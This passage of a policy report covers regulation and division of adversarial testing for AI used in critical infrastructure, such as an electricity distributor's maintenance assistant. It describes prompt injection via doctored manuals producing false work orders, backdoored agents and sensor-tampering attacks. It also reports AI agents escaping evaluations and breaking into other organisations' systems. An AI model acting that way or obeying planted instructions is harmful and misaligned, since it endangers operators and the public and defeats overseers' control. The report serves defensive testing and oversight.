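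NIST and the companies would also define distillation attacks, a form of extraction in which outsiders copy a model's abilities, and write standards for preventing them. NIST would have to publish these within a year of finishing them, but the bill sets no deadline for finishing. Harrigan argues that AI developers need to work directly with the people who defend power grids and hospitals. The distributor might get to take part, but the bill is about stopping foreign rivals from copying models and about using AI for defence, so little in it would help anyone test a maintenance assistant.

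Neither bill is close to becoming law. The Senate Commerce Committee passed a version of the first by voice vote in 2024, but it went no further. The current version went to the same committee, and PolicyRisk's *Future of Artificial Intelligence Innovation Act of 2026* still listed it as "Introduced" in September. The second went to the House science committee. This Congress ends on 3 January 2027, and sponsors will have to reintroduce any bill that hasn't passed by then.

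### Voluntary or binding

Both bills would leave companies free to ignore NIST's guidance. The main political dispute is whether developers of the most capable models should be free to ignore such guidance. The US executive order of 2 June 2026 lets them do so, while a bill called the *American AI Security Act* would remove that freedom, as the EU's AI Act already has.

The order *Promoting Advanced Artificial Intelligence Innovation and Security* (Federal Register, 2026) directs the NSA and other agencies to develop a classified method for measuring how capable AI models are in cyber operations. The NSA's director then decides how capable a model must be to count as a "covered frontier model". A developer can ask whether its model qualifies, give the government access to it, and help choose the "trusted partners" who receive it early.

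Reps. Josh Gottheimer (Democrat) and Mike Lawler (Republican) introduced the *American AI Security Act* on 10 November. MeriTalk reported that it went to the House committees on energy and commerce and on intelligence. Like the other two bills, it will lapse in January unless Congress passes it first. The duties the EU places on developers of general-purpose models have applied since August 2025. According to WSGR Data Advisor's *EU AI Act Enforcement Phase Begins* (2026), the European Commission could begin enforcing them on 2 August 2026.

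| | US order of June 2026 | *American AI Security Act* (bill) | EU AI Act |
|---|---|---|---|
| What the developer does | May give the government access for up to 30 days before the model goes to trusted partners | Must give the NSA access, and details of training and safety tests, before release or a substantial change | Must assess and reduce serious risks, document its tests and report serious incidents |
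| What the government looks for | Ability to carry out cyber operations | Help with serious cyberattacks or with chemical, biological or radiological weapons | Failure to meet the duties above |
| Who can hold up a release | Nobody, under this order | The NSA, for 30 days plus a possible 30; after that, the developer must generally follow its recommendations | No approval needed in advance, but the Commission can demand corrections |
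| If the developer refuses | No penalty | It generally can't release the model | A fine of up to €15 million or 3% of worldwide turnover, whichever is higher |

None of the three would require anyone to test the distributor's assistant. A language model could pass an NSA review because it doesn't help weapon makers, yet still follow instructions in a doctored manual.

### The case for leaving it voluntary

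The order attributes America's lead in AI to its industry's talent and to the government's refusal to impose "overly burdensome regulation". Just before the signing, David Sacks, a technology investor who has advised President Trump on AI, called unnecessary regulation "the biggest threat to innovation in America", according to the Chinese state broadcaster CGTN (2026). Tom's Hardware's *Trump signs AI executive order seeking 30-day government access to frontier models* reports that an earlier draft allowed 90 days for the voluntary review instead of 30.

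The *American AI Security Act* could delay releases. A developer that substantially changed its model every three months could spend up to 240 days a year in review, though it could use some of that time for other preparations. Supporters of the voluntary approach can also point out that developers already cooperate. OpenAI worked with the government before it released GPT-5.6 in July, and Google gave officials early access to its 3.5 Flash Cyber model. Developers who fear punishment may be less willing to hand over a version of their model with the safeguards removed.

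In September the administration extended the approach. Crowell & Moring's *White House Announces AI Responsibility Accord, Executive Orders* (2026) describes a one-page accord in which six companies promised internal controls, an internal team to check them, an outside auditor and a board committee to oversee both. President Trump called it "self-policing". CNA's *US administration officials met with signers of AI accord on Thursday* (2026) reports that the companies have since agreed to hire the auditors by 31 December and put minimum internal controls in place by 31 January 2027.

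Auditors need standards to audit against, and the accord leaves it to the companies to meet regularly and set them. Crowell & Moring warn that this could raise antitrust concerns. It also brings back the problem of conflicts of interest, since a company that helps write a standard has a reason to choose one it already meets.

### The case for making it binding

*Gottheimer Statement on White House AI Executive Order* (2026) calls the order a step in the right direction that "lacks real teeth". Gottheimer accepts that responsible developers will cooperate, citing Anthropic's conduct over its Mythos model. But a voluntary review mostly reaches developers who would have been careful anyway. MeriTalk reports that he thinks outside testing organisations lack the capacity and security clearances to replace government reviewers. He also rejects the charge that his bill would stifle innovation. New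 Jersey 101.5's *NJ congressman wants AI safety checks before powerful models go public* quotes him as saying the aim is to deploy AI safely "and win the race the right way".

The Congressional Research Service, which gives Congress nonpartisan advice, identifies similar gaps. Major developers may decline to take part, the definition of a covered model may be too narrow, and 30 days may be too short to find the risks. It also warns that federal systems holding sensitive details about models would attract attackers. Apart from developers declining to take part, these problems could also affect a compulsory review.

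Critics on the left and right have objected to the White House's secrecy about its voluntary framework for testing AI models. Forlini (2026), in *‘Baffling’: White House won’t publicly release AI model evaluation framework*, reported in August that the White House planned to show the framework only to companies that might take part. Chris McGuire of the Council on Foreign Relations objected to "secret, voluntary rules" for such an important technology. CBS News reported in *White House framework for testing AI models remains hidden* that the framework was still unpublished on 10 September. Stan (2026), in *A secret AI review framework is an incumbent advantage*, describes a coalition from left and right that wanted it published, and notes that open-source developers had largely missed the preview given to big companies.

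There may be good reasons to keep the benchmark itself classified, since a developer could train its model to score just below the threshold, and an enemy could learn what the NSA worries about. The reason for keeping the model submission procedure secret is less apparent. Secrecy also prevents operators and outside testers from learning from the method.

American policy is less voluntary in practice than on paper. Forlini reports that in June the government put export controls on Anthropic's Mythos 5 and Fable 5, which effectively took them off the market until the company had strengthened their security. Developers could not have looked up beforehand what would trigger such action or how to satisfy the government afterwards. A published law would at least let them do so, which is a reason to have one even if this case is read as proof that existing powers are enough for emergencies.

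Under the *American AI Security Act*, a developer may release a model if the government misses the deadline for reviewing it. This stops officials from blocking a product by doing nothing, but it also means that a dangerous model could be released because the NSA lacked the staff to review it in time.

A third proposal partly avoids that dependence. *Obernolte, Trahan Introduce Bipartisan FRONTIER Act to Strengthen Oversight of Advanced AI* (2026), from Rep. Jay Obernolte's office, describes a July bill that would require developers to publish information about their models and manage the risks, with duties that depend on the developer's size. According to Crowell & Moring, the bill would make many of the accord's principles law, including independent evaluation.

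### What Europe's rules have achieved so far

Under the AI Act, the strictest duties fall on general-purpose models with "systemic risk", broadly the most capable ones. Their developers must notify the European Commission, and Article 55 requires them to carry out and document adversarial testing. The Act doesn't specify how to test, but most of the relevant developers have signed a voluntary code of practice that does, according to the Commission. Europe's system is therefore partly voluntary too, since developers must test but can choose how. This seems better than putting the methods into law, because attacks change faster than legislation.

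Enforcement depends on having enough staff. Lawfare's *How Much Power Does the EU AI Office Actually Have?* cites a report by the think tank Pour Demain, which judged the planned staff and budget of the Commission's AI Office inadequate and recommended at least 160 people for supervising these models by 2030. Help Net Security's *EU begins enforcing AI Act, putting AI models under the microscope* (2026) reports that the EU has also postponed a separate set of binding duties for AI systems in high-risk uses until December 2027, and until August 2028 for systems built into regulated products.

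The first big test of the Commission's powers concerns security evaluations in which OpenAI's and Anthropic's agents broke into other organisations' systems. Bloomberg's *Anthropic, OpenAI Face Formal EU Probes Over AI Agent Escapes* reported on 4 December that the Commission planned to open formal proceedings that month or in January. A Commission spokesperson said it had so far only requested information and was assessing the answers.

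The companies may have a defence, because the Act exempts research and testing that take place before a product reaches the market. Constantin (2026), in *‘AI must remain under human direction’*, reports that lawyers disagree about how far the Act reaches. A broad reading of the exemption would cover the kind of evaluation that went wrong. However, Article 55 requires developers to reduce risks that arise from a model's development as well as from its use, and people familiar with the case told Bloomberg that the break-ins could count as a failure of risk assessment. The Commission therefore has a reasonable argument, but if the broad reading prevails, the law will do little to restrict developers' most dangerous experiments.

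Both sides of the American debate could cite these incidents, but the incidents do little to resolve it. When OpenAI's agents escaped in July, the United States was relying on voluntary agreements. The European duties had been in force for almost a year, but the Commission couldn't yet enforce them. Better evidence will come from how developers behave now that they can be fined.

### When voluntary guidance becomes a duty

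Guidance can become binding without legislation. Mondaq explains that federal purchasing rules require US government contractors to implement SP 800-53, NIST's catalogue of security controls, and it expects other NIST drafts to appear in contracts too. A supplier that sells the same product to the government and to the distributor may then apply the controls for both customers.

The distributor can use its own contracts in the same way, but only if the wording is precise. A clause such as "The supplier will follow NIST guidance on AI security" gives the distributor almost nothing to enforce, because NIST's catalogue of attacks sets no pass mark. A better clause would name the edition, list the attacks the supplier must try on the version it delivers, and give the distributor the right to see the results.

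## Who should test what: developers, suppliers, operators and outside testers

A contract clause that lists attacks to test is useful only if the company that signs it can carry them out. The supplier of the maintenance assistant has never seen the text its language model was trained on, and doesn't know how carefully the distributor's engineers read an order before they approve it. The developer, the supplier and the distributor each see a different part of the system, so they have to divide the testing.

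### What each party can see and change

A company is well placed to run a test if it can reach the part under attack and repair what it finds. For the assistant, that gives roughly this division:

| Party | What it can see | What it can change | Attacks it should test |
|---|---|---|---|
| Developer | The model's weights and training data | The model itself | Poisoning and backdoors, extraction of training data, jailbreaks, the model's tendency to follow planted instructions |
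| Supplier | The standing instructions, the document software, the connections to tools | All of these, and the choice of model | Injection through uploaded files, leaks between customers, misuse of tools, tampered components |
| Operator | Its documents, accounts, staff and procedures, and the effects of an outage | Permissions, approvals, checks outside the assistant, and whether to use it at all | The whole route to a false work order, excessive permissions, deception of the engineers who approve orders |
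| Outside testers | Whatever the others show them | Nothing | Any of the above, especially where the owner has a reason not to look hard |

A doctored safety notice passes through all three companies' work. The developer can measure how often the model follows the doctored text, the supplier can check whether its software extracts text that a person wouldn't see on the page, and the distributor can find out whether an engineer would approve the resulting order. If each company tests only its own part and a false order still gets through, each can blame the other two. The distributor should therefore lead testing of the whole route, because only it can follow an attack from the supplier portal to the crew, and its customers lose power if the attack works.

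The transformer model, by contrast, needs tests that neither its supplier nor the distributor could finish alone. If the supplier also trained the model, it can use the weights to search for the most damaging change to the sensor readings, but it needs the distributor's engineers to set a realistic limit for that search. For poisoning, the distributor can test who is able to alter its maintenance records, while the supplier retrains a copy of the model on altered records and measures the damage.

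### May an operator rely on the developer's tests?

A manager with a small budget might argue that the distributor needn't test the assistant at all:

1. The developer has tested the model against the attacks that matter, using better testers than the distributor could hire.
2. The distributor uses the same model that the developer tested.
3. If the model resists an attack, the assistant built on it will resist it too.
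4. So the distributor would learn nothing useful from its own tests.

Leading developers do have better testers, and some have automated attackers that are trained constantly. But a developer sets its testing priorities for all its customers at once, so it will probably spend more effort on requests for weapons than on orders to disconnect a transformer, which look like ordinary work.

The second premise is often false, because testers and customers may use different versions or settings. TechTarget's *AI agent security* describes the UK AI Security Institute's July tests, in which agents went outside the agreed limits in 10 of 122 runs. Anthropic's Mythos 5 was involved in 17 of the 19 incidents. Lian Jye Su, an analyst at the research firm Omdia, cautions against applying these results directly to businesses, because the institute had removed safeguards that business customers get. In this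 case, the product on sale is probably safer than the version tested. A product could just as easily be less safe than the tested version if a developer tested with all its filters on and a supplier then switched one off because it kept blocking genuine manuals.

The argument fails mainly at the third premise. Suppose the developer's model never follows an instruction planted in a document. Someone could still upload a manual with a false limit for moisture in transformer oil, and the assistant would repeat it, because the manual contains a wrong number rather than a planted instruction. If the distributor had given every engineer's account the right to open disconnection orders, a dishonest employee could ask for one. And if two of six engineers approve a false order after a phone call, as in the exercise described earlier, the weakness is in a procedure the developer doesn't know about.

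The premise can also be wrong in the distributor's favour. A model that follows every planted instruction can't disconnect anything if the maintenance system rejects orders without an inspection record. Cliff Steinhauer of the National Cybersecurity Alliance told TechTarget that "instruction is not containment", meaning that if an agent must not reach a system, something other than the agent has to stop it. Only a test at the site can show whether that barrier works.

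The manager's argument holds for flaws in the model that no operator could find or repair. Hu and colleagues' poisoned agents behaved almost perfectly until the trigger appeared, so the distributor could test for a year without noticing such a backdoor, and it couldn't retrain the model if it did find one. The same is true of poisoned training text and jailbreaks that help people make weapons. The distributor should leave these flaws to the developer.

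But being the only one who can do a test doesn't mean the developer has done it well. The distributor still needs to see results for the version it uses, preferably checked by an outsider, and to limit what the assistant could do if the developer missed something. Some operators have nobody who could run even the local tests. That is a serious practical problem, but it doesn't make the third premise true.

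### The 2024 framework from Homeland Security

On 14 November 2024 the US Department of Homeland Security (DHS) released the *Roles and Responsibilities Framework for Artificial Intelligence in Critical Infrastructure*, which set out its own division of these duties for 16 critical infrastructure sectors. The framework was voluntary, and Federal News Network's *DHS unveils ‘practical’ AI responsibilities for critical infrastructure* reported at the time that DHS left adoption to companies.

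The law firm Baker McKenzie summarises the duties the framework set for five groups: cloud and computing providers, AI developers, infrastructure owners and operators, civil society, and the public sector. Developers were to evaluate real-world risks, run a process for reporting and reducing vulnerabilities, and support independent assessments. Operators were to buy AI responsibly, evaluate each use of it, keep suitable human oversight, and carry out TEVV periodically and after incidents. The framework encouraged civil society groups to consider critical infrastructure when working on red-teaming standards.

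The DHS framework agrees with the division above on the main point, that operators have to test too, but it is less helpful about suppliers. DHS defined a developer as anyone who develops, trains or "enable[s] access to" AI models or applications, so the company that packaged the maintenance assistant and the company that trained its model would both count as developers. An operator couldn't tell from the framework which of them should test the document software.

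DHS wrote the framework with an AI Safety and Security Board set up under President Biden's executive order. DHS's *Notice of Termination of Discretionary Federal Advisory Committees* (2025) abolished that board from 7 March 2025, along with the Critical Infrastructure Partnership Advisory Council. CISA's *Partner AI Publications* page still listed the framework in October 2025, and HSToday's *Agentic AI Expands Critical Infrastructure Attack Surface Beyond Governance* cites it as part of the federal response to the risks of AI agents. DHS doesn't seem to have withdrawn the framework, so an operator can use it as a checklist, but it would be unwise to treat it as current policy or to expect a new edition.

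In April 2026 NIST announced a profile for critical infrastructure that would help operators explain their requirements to developers and others in the supply chain. The concept note, *Artificial Intelligence Risk Management Framework* (Sheh and Stanley, 2026), describes the profile's aims but contains no contract wording, so the distributor has to draft its own.

### What to ask for in a contract

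The distributor's strongest bargaining position is before it signs. It could ask the assistant's supplier for the following, with the periods serving only as examples:

| Request | What the clause should settle |
|---|---|
| Test evidence | Results for the version and settings delivered, including the number of attempts, the testers' access and the attacks they didn't try |
| Permission to test | The distributor and its hired testers may attack a replica and send attack messages to the hosted model, on agreed dates |
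| Notice of changes | 30 days' warning before any change to the model, standing instructions, filters or tools, and same-day notice of emergency fixes |
| Duty to repair | The supplier disables a dangerous function within 24 hours and provides a repair or an outside safeguard within 30 days, followed by a retest |
| Shared findings | The supplier passes on relevant flaws that the developer or other customers find |
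| Use of reports | The distributor may show test reports to its regulator, insurer and hired testers |
| A way out | The distributor may leave without penalty if a serious flaw stays open past the deadline |

The repair clause has to allow for flaws that nobody can fix, such as prompt injection. The supplier can promise to disable the work-order tool, because it can keep that promise and the distributor can check it. A careful supplier wouldn't sign a promise to "correct all vulnerabilities", which would be worthless for prompt injection anyway.

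Several of these clauses are harder to obtain because the distributor has no contract with the model's developer. The supplier can't allow attacks on the developer's servers without the developer's permission, or promise 30 days' notice of a change if the developer gives it only a week. It has to get these terms from the developer before it can offer them to the distributor. A supplier with a few hundred customers may have some influence with a large AI company, but the distributor alone would have almost none.

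Suppliers may reasonably object that detailed results would help an attacker. A confidentiality agreement and a short list of permitted readers should deal with that. If the supplier still refuses to show evidence or allow testing, the distributor can buy the assistant without the work-order tool and use it only to answer questions.

### Employees or outsiders

CISA counts only third-party evaluation as red teaming, but most of the tests in the first table would never happen if developers and suppliers waited for outsiders. Employees know where the old code is, can test every week, and can repeat an attack an hour after a colleague has fixed the flaw. But they have careers at the company whose product they criticise, and they tend to share its assumptions about what could go wrong.

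Outside testers are freer to report bad news and bring habits from other systems. Boise State Public Radio's *OpenAI announces new AI safety program; researchers worry it won't be enough* (2026) notes that outside researchers have found safety loopholes that AI companies had missed. But outside testers usually have too little time. Mother Jones' *OpenAI's "independent assessment" doesn't look independent at all* (2026) reports that the three outside researchers who investigated OpenAI after its agents broke into Hugging Face in July had two days on site at first and six in total. They had so much material that they delegated much of the analysis to AI agents, whose judgement they considered significantly worse than a human researcher's.

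The distributor could sensibly have its own staff repeat known attacks after each change, and hire outsiders for the yearly exercise and for any question whose answer might embarrass the manager responsible for the assistant. It can't run the tests on the model itself, which raises the harder question of who checks the developer.

### What Anthropic and OpenAI let outsiders see

In autumn 2026 both companies announced that outside evaluators would work inside their offices. In September Anthropic named Faculty, the AI business of the consultancy Accenture, as its first such evaluator. In October it announced that it had started giving METR, a nonprofit that evaluates advanced models, access. Anthropic's *An update on independent evaluators* (2026) explains that the company can't publish everything relevant to safety, because some of it is commercially sensitive or would help malicious people.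 So it lets evaluators see the material and report their conclusions.

CNA's *Anthropic grants outside evaluator METR employee-level access in AI safety push* describes three levels of access that Anthropic gives outside evaluators. At the lowest level, evaluators study a narrow question and need Anthropic's approval to publish. SecureBio, a biosecurity nonprofit, has this level of access and is reviewing one chapter of a risk report. Evaluators at the middle level see more and can publish without approval. Anthropic can require redactions, but the evaluators can dispute them in public. METR, at the top level, has similar publication rights and access like an employee's.

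OpenAI followed on 16 November, when its *Our first phase of embedded assessments* named Apollo Research, Goodfire, METR and Transluce as assessors. Each has a separate agreement with OpenAI. Transluce's *Announcing an Embedded Assessment Pilot with OpenAI* gives the terms of its agreement in unusual detail, and *OpenAI Somewhat Embeds Good Evaluators*, by the blogger Zvi Mowshowitz, quotes the terms of Apollo's.

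| | METR at Anthropic | Transluce at OpenAI | Apollo Research at OpenAI |
|---|---|---|---|
| Scale | Six people | Six weeks from early December | Six people for four months |
| Access | Internal systems, about as much as Anthropic's own risk assessors have | A handful of models and their unedited reasoning, selected internal tests, past transcripts | Selected models, training data, test results and monitoring records |
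| Limits | No customer data, legally privileged information or model architecture | OpenAI decides whether to grant further requests | OpenAI can withhold information on technical, security or intellectual-property grounds |
| Publication | Anthropic has no veto but can require narrow redactions | Transluce controls the report, but OpenAI can request redactions, and results on internal-only models stay private | OpenAI can't request a redaction simply because a finding is unfavourable |

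OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman, promised "employee-like access" in September, but Transluce says its access is not comparable to that. Mother Jones, whose parent organisation has sued OpenAI, concludes that the assessments aren't truly independent, partly because OpenAI approves members of the research teams and chooses which employees they can speak to.

The complaint about approving team members is the weaker one. Transluce reports that OpenAI can screen its staff for security, confidentiality and conflicts of interest, and the distributor would check hired testers in much the same way. Control over conversations with employees is more worrying. Sydney Von Arx, founder of the research group Nightingale, told Boise State Public Radio that employees help outsiders find their blind spots, and that none of the assessors can read OpenAI's internal messages. Apollo also can't publish what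 an employee tells it unless OpenAI confirms the statement or Apollo can establish it independently. It may say that OpenAI refused to confirm something, so readers would at least know that a gap exists.

OpenAI replied that no standards exist for this kind of assessment, that it expects to deepen the arrangements, and that assessors can ask to speak to other employees. Some of Transluce's terms are good. Transluce takes no payment from OpenAI, will publish a list of the access it requested but didn't get, and will give its full findings to a safety committee of the OpenAI Foundation's board.

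Anthropic wants evaluators who hold no equity in the company and don't depend on it, but it pays Accenture to evaluate it, as Stanciuc (2026) points out in *Anthropic is funding its own independent evaluator*. The company acknowledges that pooled or government funding would be better. Its *Partnering with Accenture on embedded evaluation* (2026) also says that Anthropic remains responsible for the safety of its models, whoever evaluates them.

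These terms came from hard bargaining. The Indian Express' *Behind AI industry's call for independent reviews* reports that, according to people familiar with the talks, both companies still wanted strict control on 5 October over what was published. Anthropic said this did not describe all of its discussions, and OpenAI said it wasn't seeking approval rights over whole reports. Without a law or an agreed standard, either company could offer its next evaluator less favourable terms.

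The distributor should read the published reports, because they may contain the best available evidence about flaws it can't look for itself. The ban on results from internal-only models affects it little, since it buys released ones. The ban matters more to the public, because the July break-in happened during OpenAI's own testing. None of these evaluators will look at the distributor's documents or approval screens, but it can still model its own agreements on theirs. If the supplier shows hired testers the assistant's standing instructions and then wants parts of their report removed, the agreement should allow the testers to say that the cuts affected their conclusions.

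### Authorisation, test records and insurance

Breaking into a computer without authorisation is a crime in many countries, for example under the Computer Fraud and Abuse Act in the United States and the Computer Misuse Act in Britain. The written authorisation described earlier therefore protects the testers too, provided that the person who signs it has the authority to do so, which an account manager at the supplier may not have.

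A test that gets out of control can become part of a court case. ITPro's *OpenAI pens AI safety agreement with four firms* reports that California's attorney general, who is suing OpenAI, called the Hugging Face attack one of 80 incidents that showed a "loss of control".

Test reports can also become evidence. TechTarget's *What to know about red team testing and the law* summarises a panel at the 2026 RSAC security conference, where the consultant Kip Boyle warned that the other side in a lawsuit may be able to obtain such reports. American companies sometimes try to protect them with attorney-client privilege, which keeps communications with a lawyer for legal advice confidential, but Boyle said that copying a lawyer into emails isn't enough. David Patariu, an attorney on the panel, said that companies should take legal advice before they start testing, because claiming privilege afterwards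 would look like an attempt to hide documents.

A distributor that shares a legally privileged report with its supplier can lose the privilege, but the supplier needs the technical findings to make repairs. One solution is to keep the lawyer's advice separate from the technical report and assume that a court may read the report.

The most dangerous record is a serious finding that nobody acted on. The distributor can't fully fix prompt injection, so some serious findings will stay open. For these, it should record why it kept using the assistant, which safeguards it added, who accepted the remaining risk and when they will review it. Patariu argues against avoiding such records by not testing, because regulators and boards will ask to see what a company did, and one with nothing to show will appear to have an inadequate security programme.

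Joey Melo, a red-team specialist at the security company CrowdStrike, predicted on the same panel that regulators and insurers will increasingly require adversarial testing. His employer sells such testing, so his forecast deserves some caution, but insurers already have an interest in knowing who tested what. If the distributor tells an insurer that it has tested its AI systems when it has only read the developer's results, the insurer may have grounds to dispute a claim after a false order cuts off the power.

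## Applying the guidance across critical infrastructure

A careless security test can cut off the power, just as a false work order can. An earlier edition of NIST's guide to OT security describes a gas utility that hired consultants to test its office network. The consultants strayed into a section connected to the pipeline controls and the control system locked up, so the utility couldn't send gas through its pipelines for four hours. Operators of physical equipment therefore need guidance on where and when to run a test, as well as which attacks to try.

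### What changes when AI touches physical equipment

If a test damages a large transformer, the electricity distributor may wait many months for a new one, whereas a crashed web server only needs a restart. Old controllers can also fail when they receive traffic that a modern computer would ignore, so even a read-only scan carries some risk.

A transformer can stay in service for forty years, and in that time the distributor might replace the model that monitors it a dozen times. *Principles for the Secure Integration of Artificial Intelligence in Operational Technology* (CISA and eight other agencies, 2025) warns that many sites rely on older equipment without standard data formats. A test replica built with this year's sensors may behave differently from a substation fitted out in 1995. When the distributor retires old sensors and controllers, it should keep a few for the test bench.

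Response time also matters. A maintenance assistant that takes ten seconds to answer is annoying, but a model that helps control a circuit breaker may have only a fraction of a second to respond. The agencies tell operators to test for delay and compatibility, as they would with any new OT system. An attacker could also try to slow a model down without changing its outputs.

Staff need to be able to work without the AI. In *Load-Bearing*, a Carnegie Endowment paper, Pendleton, Levite and Kolasky (2026) expect AI to replace some infrastructure workers, which would leave fewer chances for a person to step in or reverse a decision. CISA and its partners worry that people who rely on AI may gradually forget how to do the work by hand. At the distributor, engineers who stopped taking oil samples because the model was usually right would have nothing to check it against. The agencies suggest training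 staff to compare the AI's output with other evidence, such as voltage readings, vibration and what they can see and hear. The simplest way to test whether the engineers can manage without the model is to switch it off for a day and ask them which transformers need attention.

### Staged testing under the joint principles

The agencies want operators to test AI systems in stages. Early tests run on equipment built for testing and can be crude so that the team can repeat them quickly. Later tests use realistic systems that are not in service, with real hardware connected. The AI system should move into production for further tests only after "sufficient testing" on these systems. Software copies of controllers can speed up testing where the physical effects don't matter.

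For the transformer model, the distributor could begin by feeding altered readings to a copy of the model on a laptop. It could then connect a spare gas sensor on a bench, using the same data link as at a substation, and tamper with the sensor. In the last stage, the distributor would run the model on live readings for a few months without attacking anything. Engineers would keep to their old inspection schedule and compare the model's warnings with what they find.

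The agencies also ask operators to understand how false alarms compare with the base rate, meaning how often real faults occur. Suppose the distributor monitors 4,000 transformers and 40 will fail within a year. The model catches 36 of them and wrongly flags 3% of the other 3,960, which is about 119. Only 23% of its 155 warnings are real. An attacker who pushed another 300 healthy units over the threshold would reduce that share to 8% without hiding any failing transformers, and the inspection team might take months to reach the failing ones. Most evasion tests cover only suppressed alarms, so testers should also try this attack.

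The document also advises operators to limit AI's active control of equipment unless a person is involved, set thresholds at which a process returns to ordinary automation or manual work, and prefer designs that send data out of the OT network without letting anything back in. It states that language models "almost certainly should not be used to make safety decisions" in OT.

The agencies place AI uses on the Purdue Model, a common scheme that runs from field devices such as sensors (level 0) to business networks (levels 4 and 5). Predictive models usually work at levels 0 to 3 and language models at levels 4 and 5. The distributor's assistant works at the business level. A test that stopped at the network boundary would miss the physical effect of a false work order, because a crew that receives one will drive to the substation and disconnect the transformer, no matter how the business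 network is separated from the equipment.

The document offers little guidance on testing. It mentions AI red teaming in only one line, which is part of an example about monitoring a predictive maintenance system and advises doing it "regularly". It lists no attacks and specifies no test result that should stop a project. A worked example about using AI to predict generator failures names one risk, that staff might replace equipment too early. It omits the more dangerous error, in which the model scores a failing generator as healthy. The guidance is voluntary, and the document acknowledges that current international standards for AI mostly suit office IT. In *CISA Issues New AI Security Guidance for Critical Infrastructure* (Robb, 2026), Floris Dankaart of the security consultancy NCC Group makes the same point about AI guidance in general. He expects OT teams' lack of AI skills to be a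 major problem and advises starting with small pilot projects.

### NIST's profile for critical infrastructure

NIST may eventually supply some of the missing detail in a profile that adapts its AI Risk Management Framework to critical infrastructure. The April 2026 concept note by Sheh and Stanley proposes that the profile support rigorous test, evaluation, verification, and validation (TEVV) and emphasize resistance to attack at every stage of a system's life. It also proposes covering conditions that guidance for chatbots can leave out: old equipment, sites spread over long distances, and systems that must behave predictably and fail safely.

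They give the example of plant monitoring that withstands hostile inputs and detects when conditions move outside its verified range. This example fits the transformer model well. The distributor could test whether the model detects such conditions by feeding it readings from a heatwave hotter than any in its training data. A good system would report that it can't give a reliable score instead of producing a confident number.

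The note sets an agenda and asks for contributions, so operators can't yet use it for testing. As of 30 September 2026, NIST had not announced a draft of the profile on its AI programme page. It had released TEVV-Athlon, a general framework for evaluating AI systems, with comments due by 6 October. Operators that want the profile to reflect their equipment can still join the community of interest that NIST is consulting.

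### The Energy Department's testbeds

American energy companies can already test attacks on their AI models using Mjölnir, a testbed that the Department of Energy's *CESER and Lawrence Livermore National Laboratory Launch AI Testbed* (2026) announced in April. CESER is the department's office for energy security. Electric utilities, grid operators, technology suppliers, laboratories, research institutions and "other qualified organizations" may use the testbed. They upload a model, run a range of attacks on it, and get estimates of how likely it is to behave wrongly or unsafely or to expose confidential data, and of how it performs when something has failed or an attacker has got in. Users can compare several models under the same attacks, which would help a distributor choose between two suppliers.

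The distributor probably couldn't upload the transformer model, because buying the product may not have given it the right to copy the model inside. It could give the supplier its engineers' limits on altered readings and ask the supplier to run the tests and share the results. But testing the model alone wouldn't show whether the second gas sensor, an engineer who doubts a reading, or some other safeguard would catch the error.

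In July the Department of Energy extended the testbed to language models and agents. *CESER Releases New Testbed to Advance LLM and Agentic AI Evaluation* (2026) describes two methods in the new system, Stormbreaker. In "configuration transfer", users change one or more components, such as the instructions or a tool, and measure the effect. In "limit discovery", they make a scenario steadily harder until the model fails.

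Both methods would suit the maintenance assistant. Testers could keep the doctored safety notice the same and change only the assistant's standing instructions, then only its tools, to learn which change prevents the false order. For limit discovery, they could start with a crude planted instruction and make each version look more like a genuine notice. But the department presents Stormbreaker mainly as a way to find out what AI can do for defenders or attackers in power systems, and says little about hostile documents. Before planning to use the testbed, the distributor should ask whether it can add its document library.

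Neither announcement includes test results, so it is hard to judge whether Mjölnir's attacks are strong enough for a good score to be strong evidence that a system is secure, particularly since attackers who adapt to a defence have beaten many defences that looked secure. The department could help by publishing anonymous results, with the number of attempts and the access the attacks assumed.

### CISA's red-team assessments

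CISA already runs a service that operators could extend to AI. Its red team attacks infrastructure organisations that ask for an assessment and observes whether anyone notices. In one exercise (CISA, 2024), the team reached a human-machine interface, the dashboard from which staff monitor operational technology (OT).

In August 2026 CISA published the results of two assessments it had run at the same time with similar methods. Paganini (2026) gives the details in *CISA Red Team Fully Compromised Two Critical Infrastructure Orgs*. At the first organisation, which provides government services, the testers found a web application that still had its default password. They used the application to send phishing emails from a genuine internal address and took over four workstations. The security staff were receiving thousands of false alerts. They looked at some alerts caused by the intrusion, but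 couldn't work out who owned the system involved and dismissed them. The testers read the security team's email to check whether anyone had noticed the intrusion and found that nobody had.

The second was a water and wastewater utility, described in *CISA’s Red Team Advisory Puts a Water Utility Under the Microscope* (2026) by WaterISAC, which shares security information among water utilities. The utility's staff isolated three phished computers within 2, 10 and 20 minutes, so the testers had to continue as though they had already broken in. They then found a password in plain text, gained control of the network and could read every employee's email. They also found a way to a gateway computer in front of the control network. Their software couldn't run there because the computer had no outbound internet connection, and the staff cut it off.

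WaterISAC attributes the utility's performance to knowing what normal activity looked like and letting defenders act quickly, rather than to a bigger budget. Two organisations are too few to prove that, and the first also had several security teams that couldn't see each other's alerts. Still, a utility could adopt both practices without buying anything.

These exercises attacked conventional networks, accounts and cloud services. A team that has got that far could test an AI system for little extra cost:

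| What the red team can already do | AI test to add |
|---|---|
| Send email from an employee's account | Send the assistant's document library a harmless marked notice from a trusted colleague, and see whether it gets in |
| Reach business systems | Find out whether the stolen account can change the assistant's instructions, permissions or sensor records |
| Measure how quickly staff respond | Have a copy of the assistant open orders at an unusual rate, and time the first alert |
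| Reach the edge of the control network | Stop there, and replay altered sensor readings on the test bench |

The third test depends on knowing how many orders the assistant opens on an ordinary day, the kind of baseline that helped the water utility. CISA would need AI specialists on the team, but the operator would avoid paying for a second exercise with its own contracts, contacts and stop rules. Bennet (2026) notes in *CISA Rolls Out Red Team Advisory to Sharpen Cyber Defense Practices* that each organisation also receives a detailed private report. The AI findings would therefore reach the people who repair the network.

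### Five sectors compared

Existing test duties differ widely, and an AI test is easier to introduce where a company already has to let people attack its systems. The table gives one prominent example for each sector and a rough picture of its staff:

| Sector | Existing duty | Staff | What a failure can do |
|---|---|---|---|
| Electricity | US operators of the high-voltage grid assess vulnerabilities at least every 15 months; the most important control systems need an active test every 36 months | Strong in engineering; larger companies have security teams | Black out a region and disrupt the other four sectors |
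| Water | US systems serving more than 3,300 people review their risks, including computer systems, every five years | Often a handful of people | Stop the supply or make it unsafe, perhaps before anyone notices |
| Health | US providers periodically evaluate how they protect electronic patient data | Many clinicians, few security specialists | Injure patients or expose their records |
| Finance | Large EU firms undergo a realistic attack on live systems at least every three years | Dedicated security teams and experienced hired testers | Halt payments or lose customers' money |
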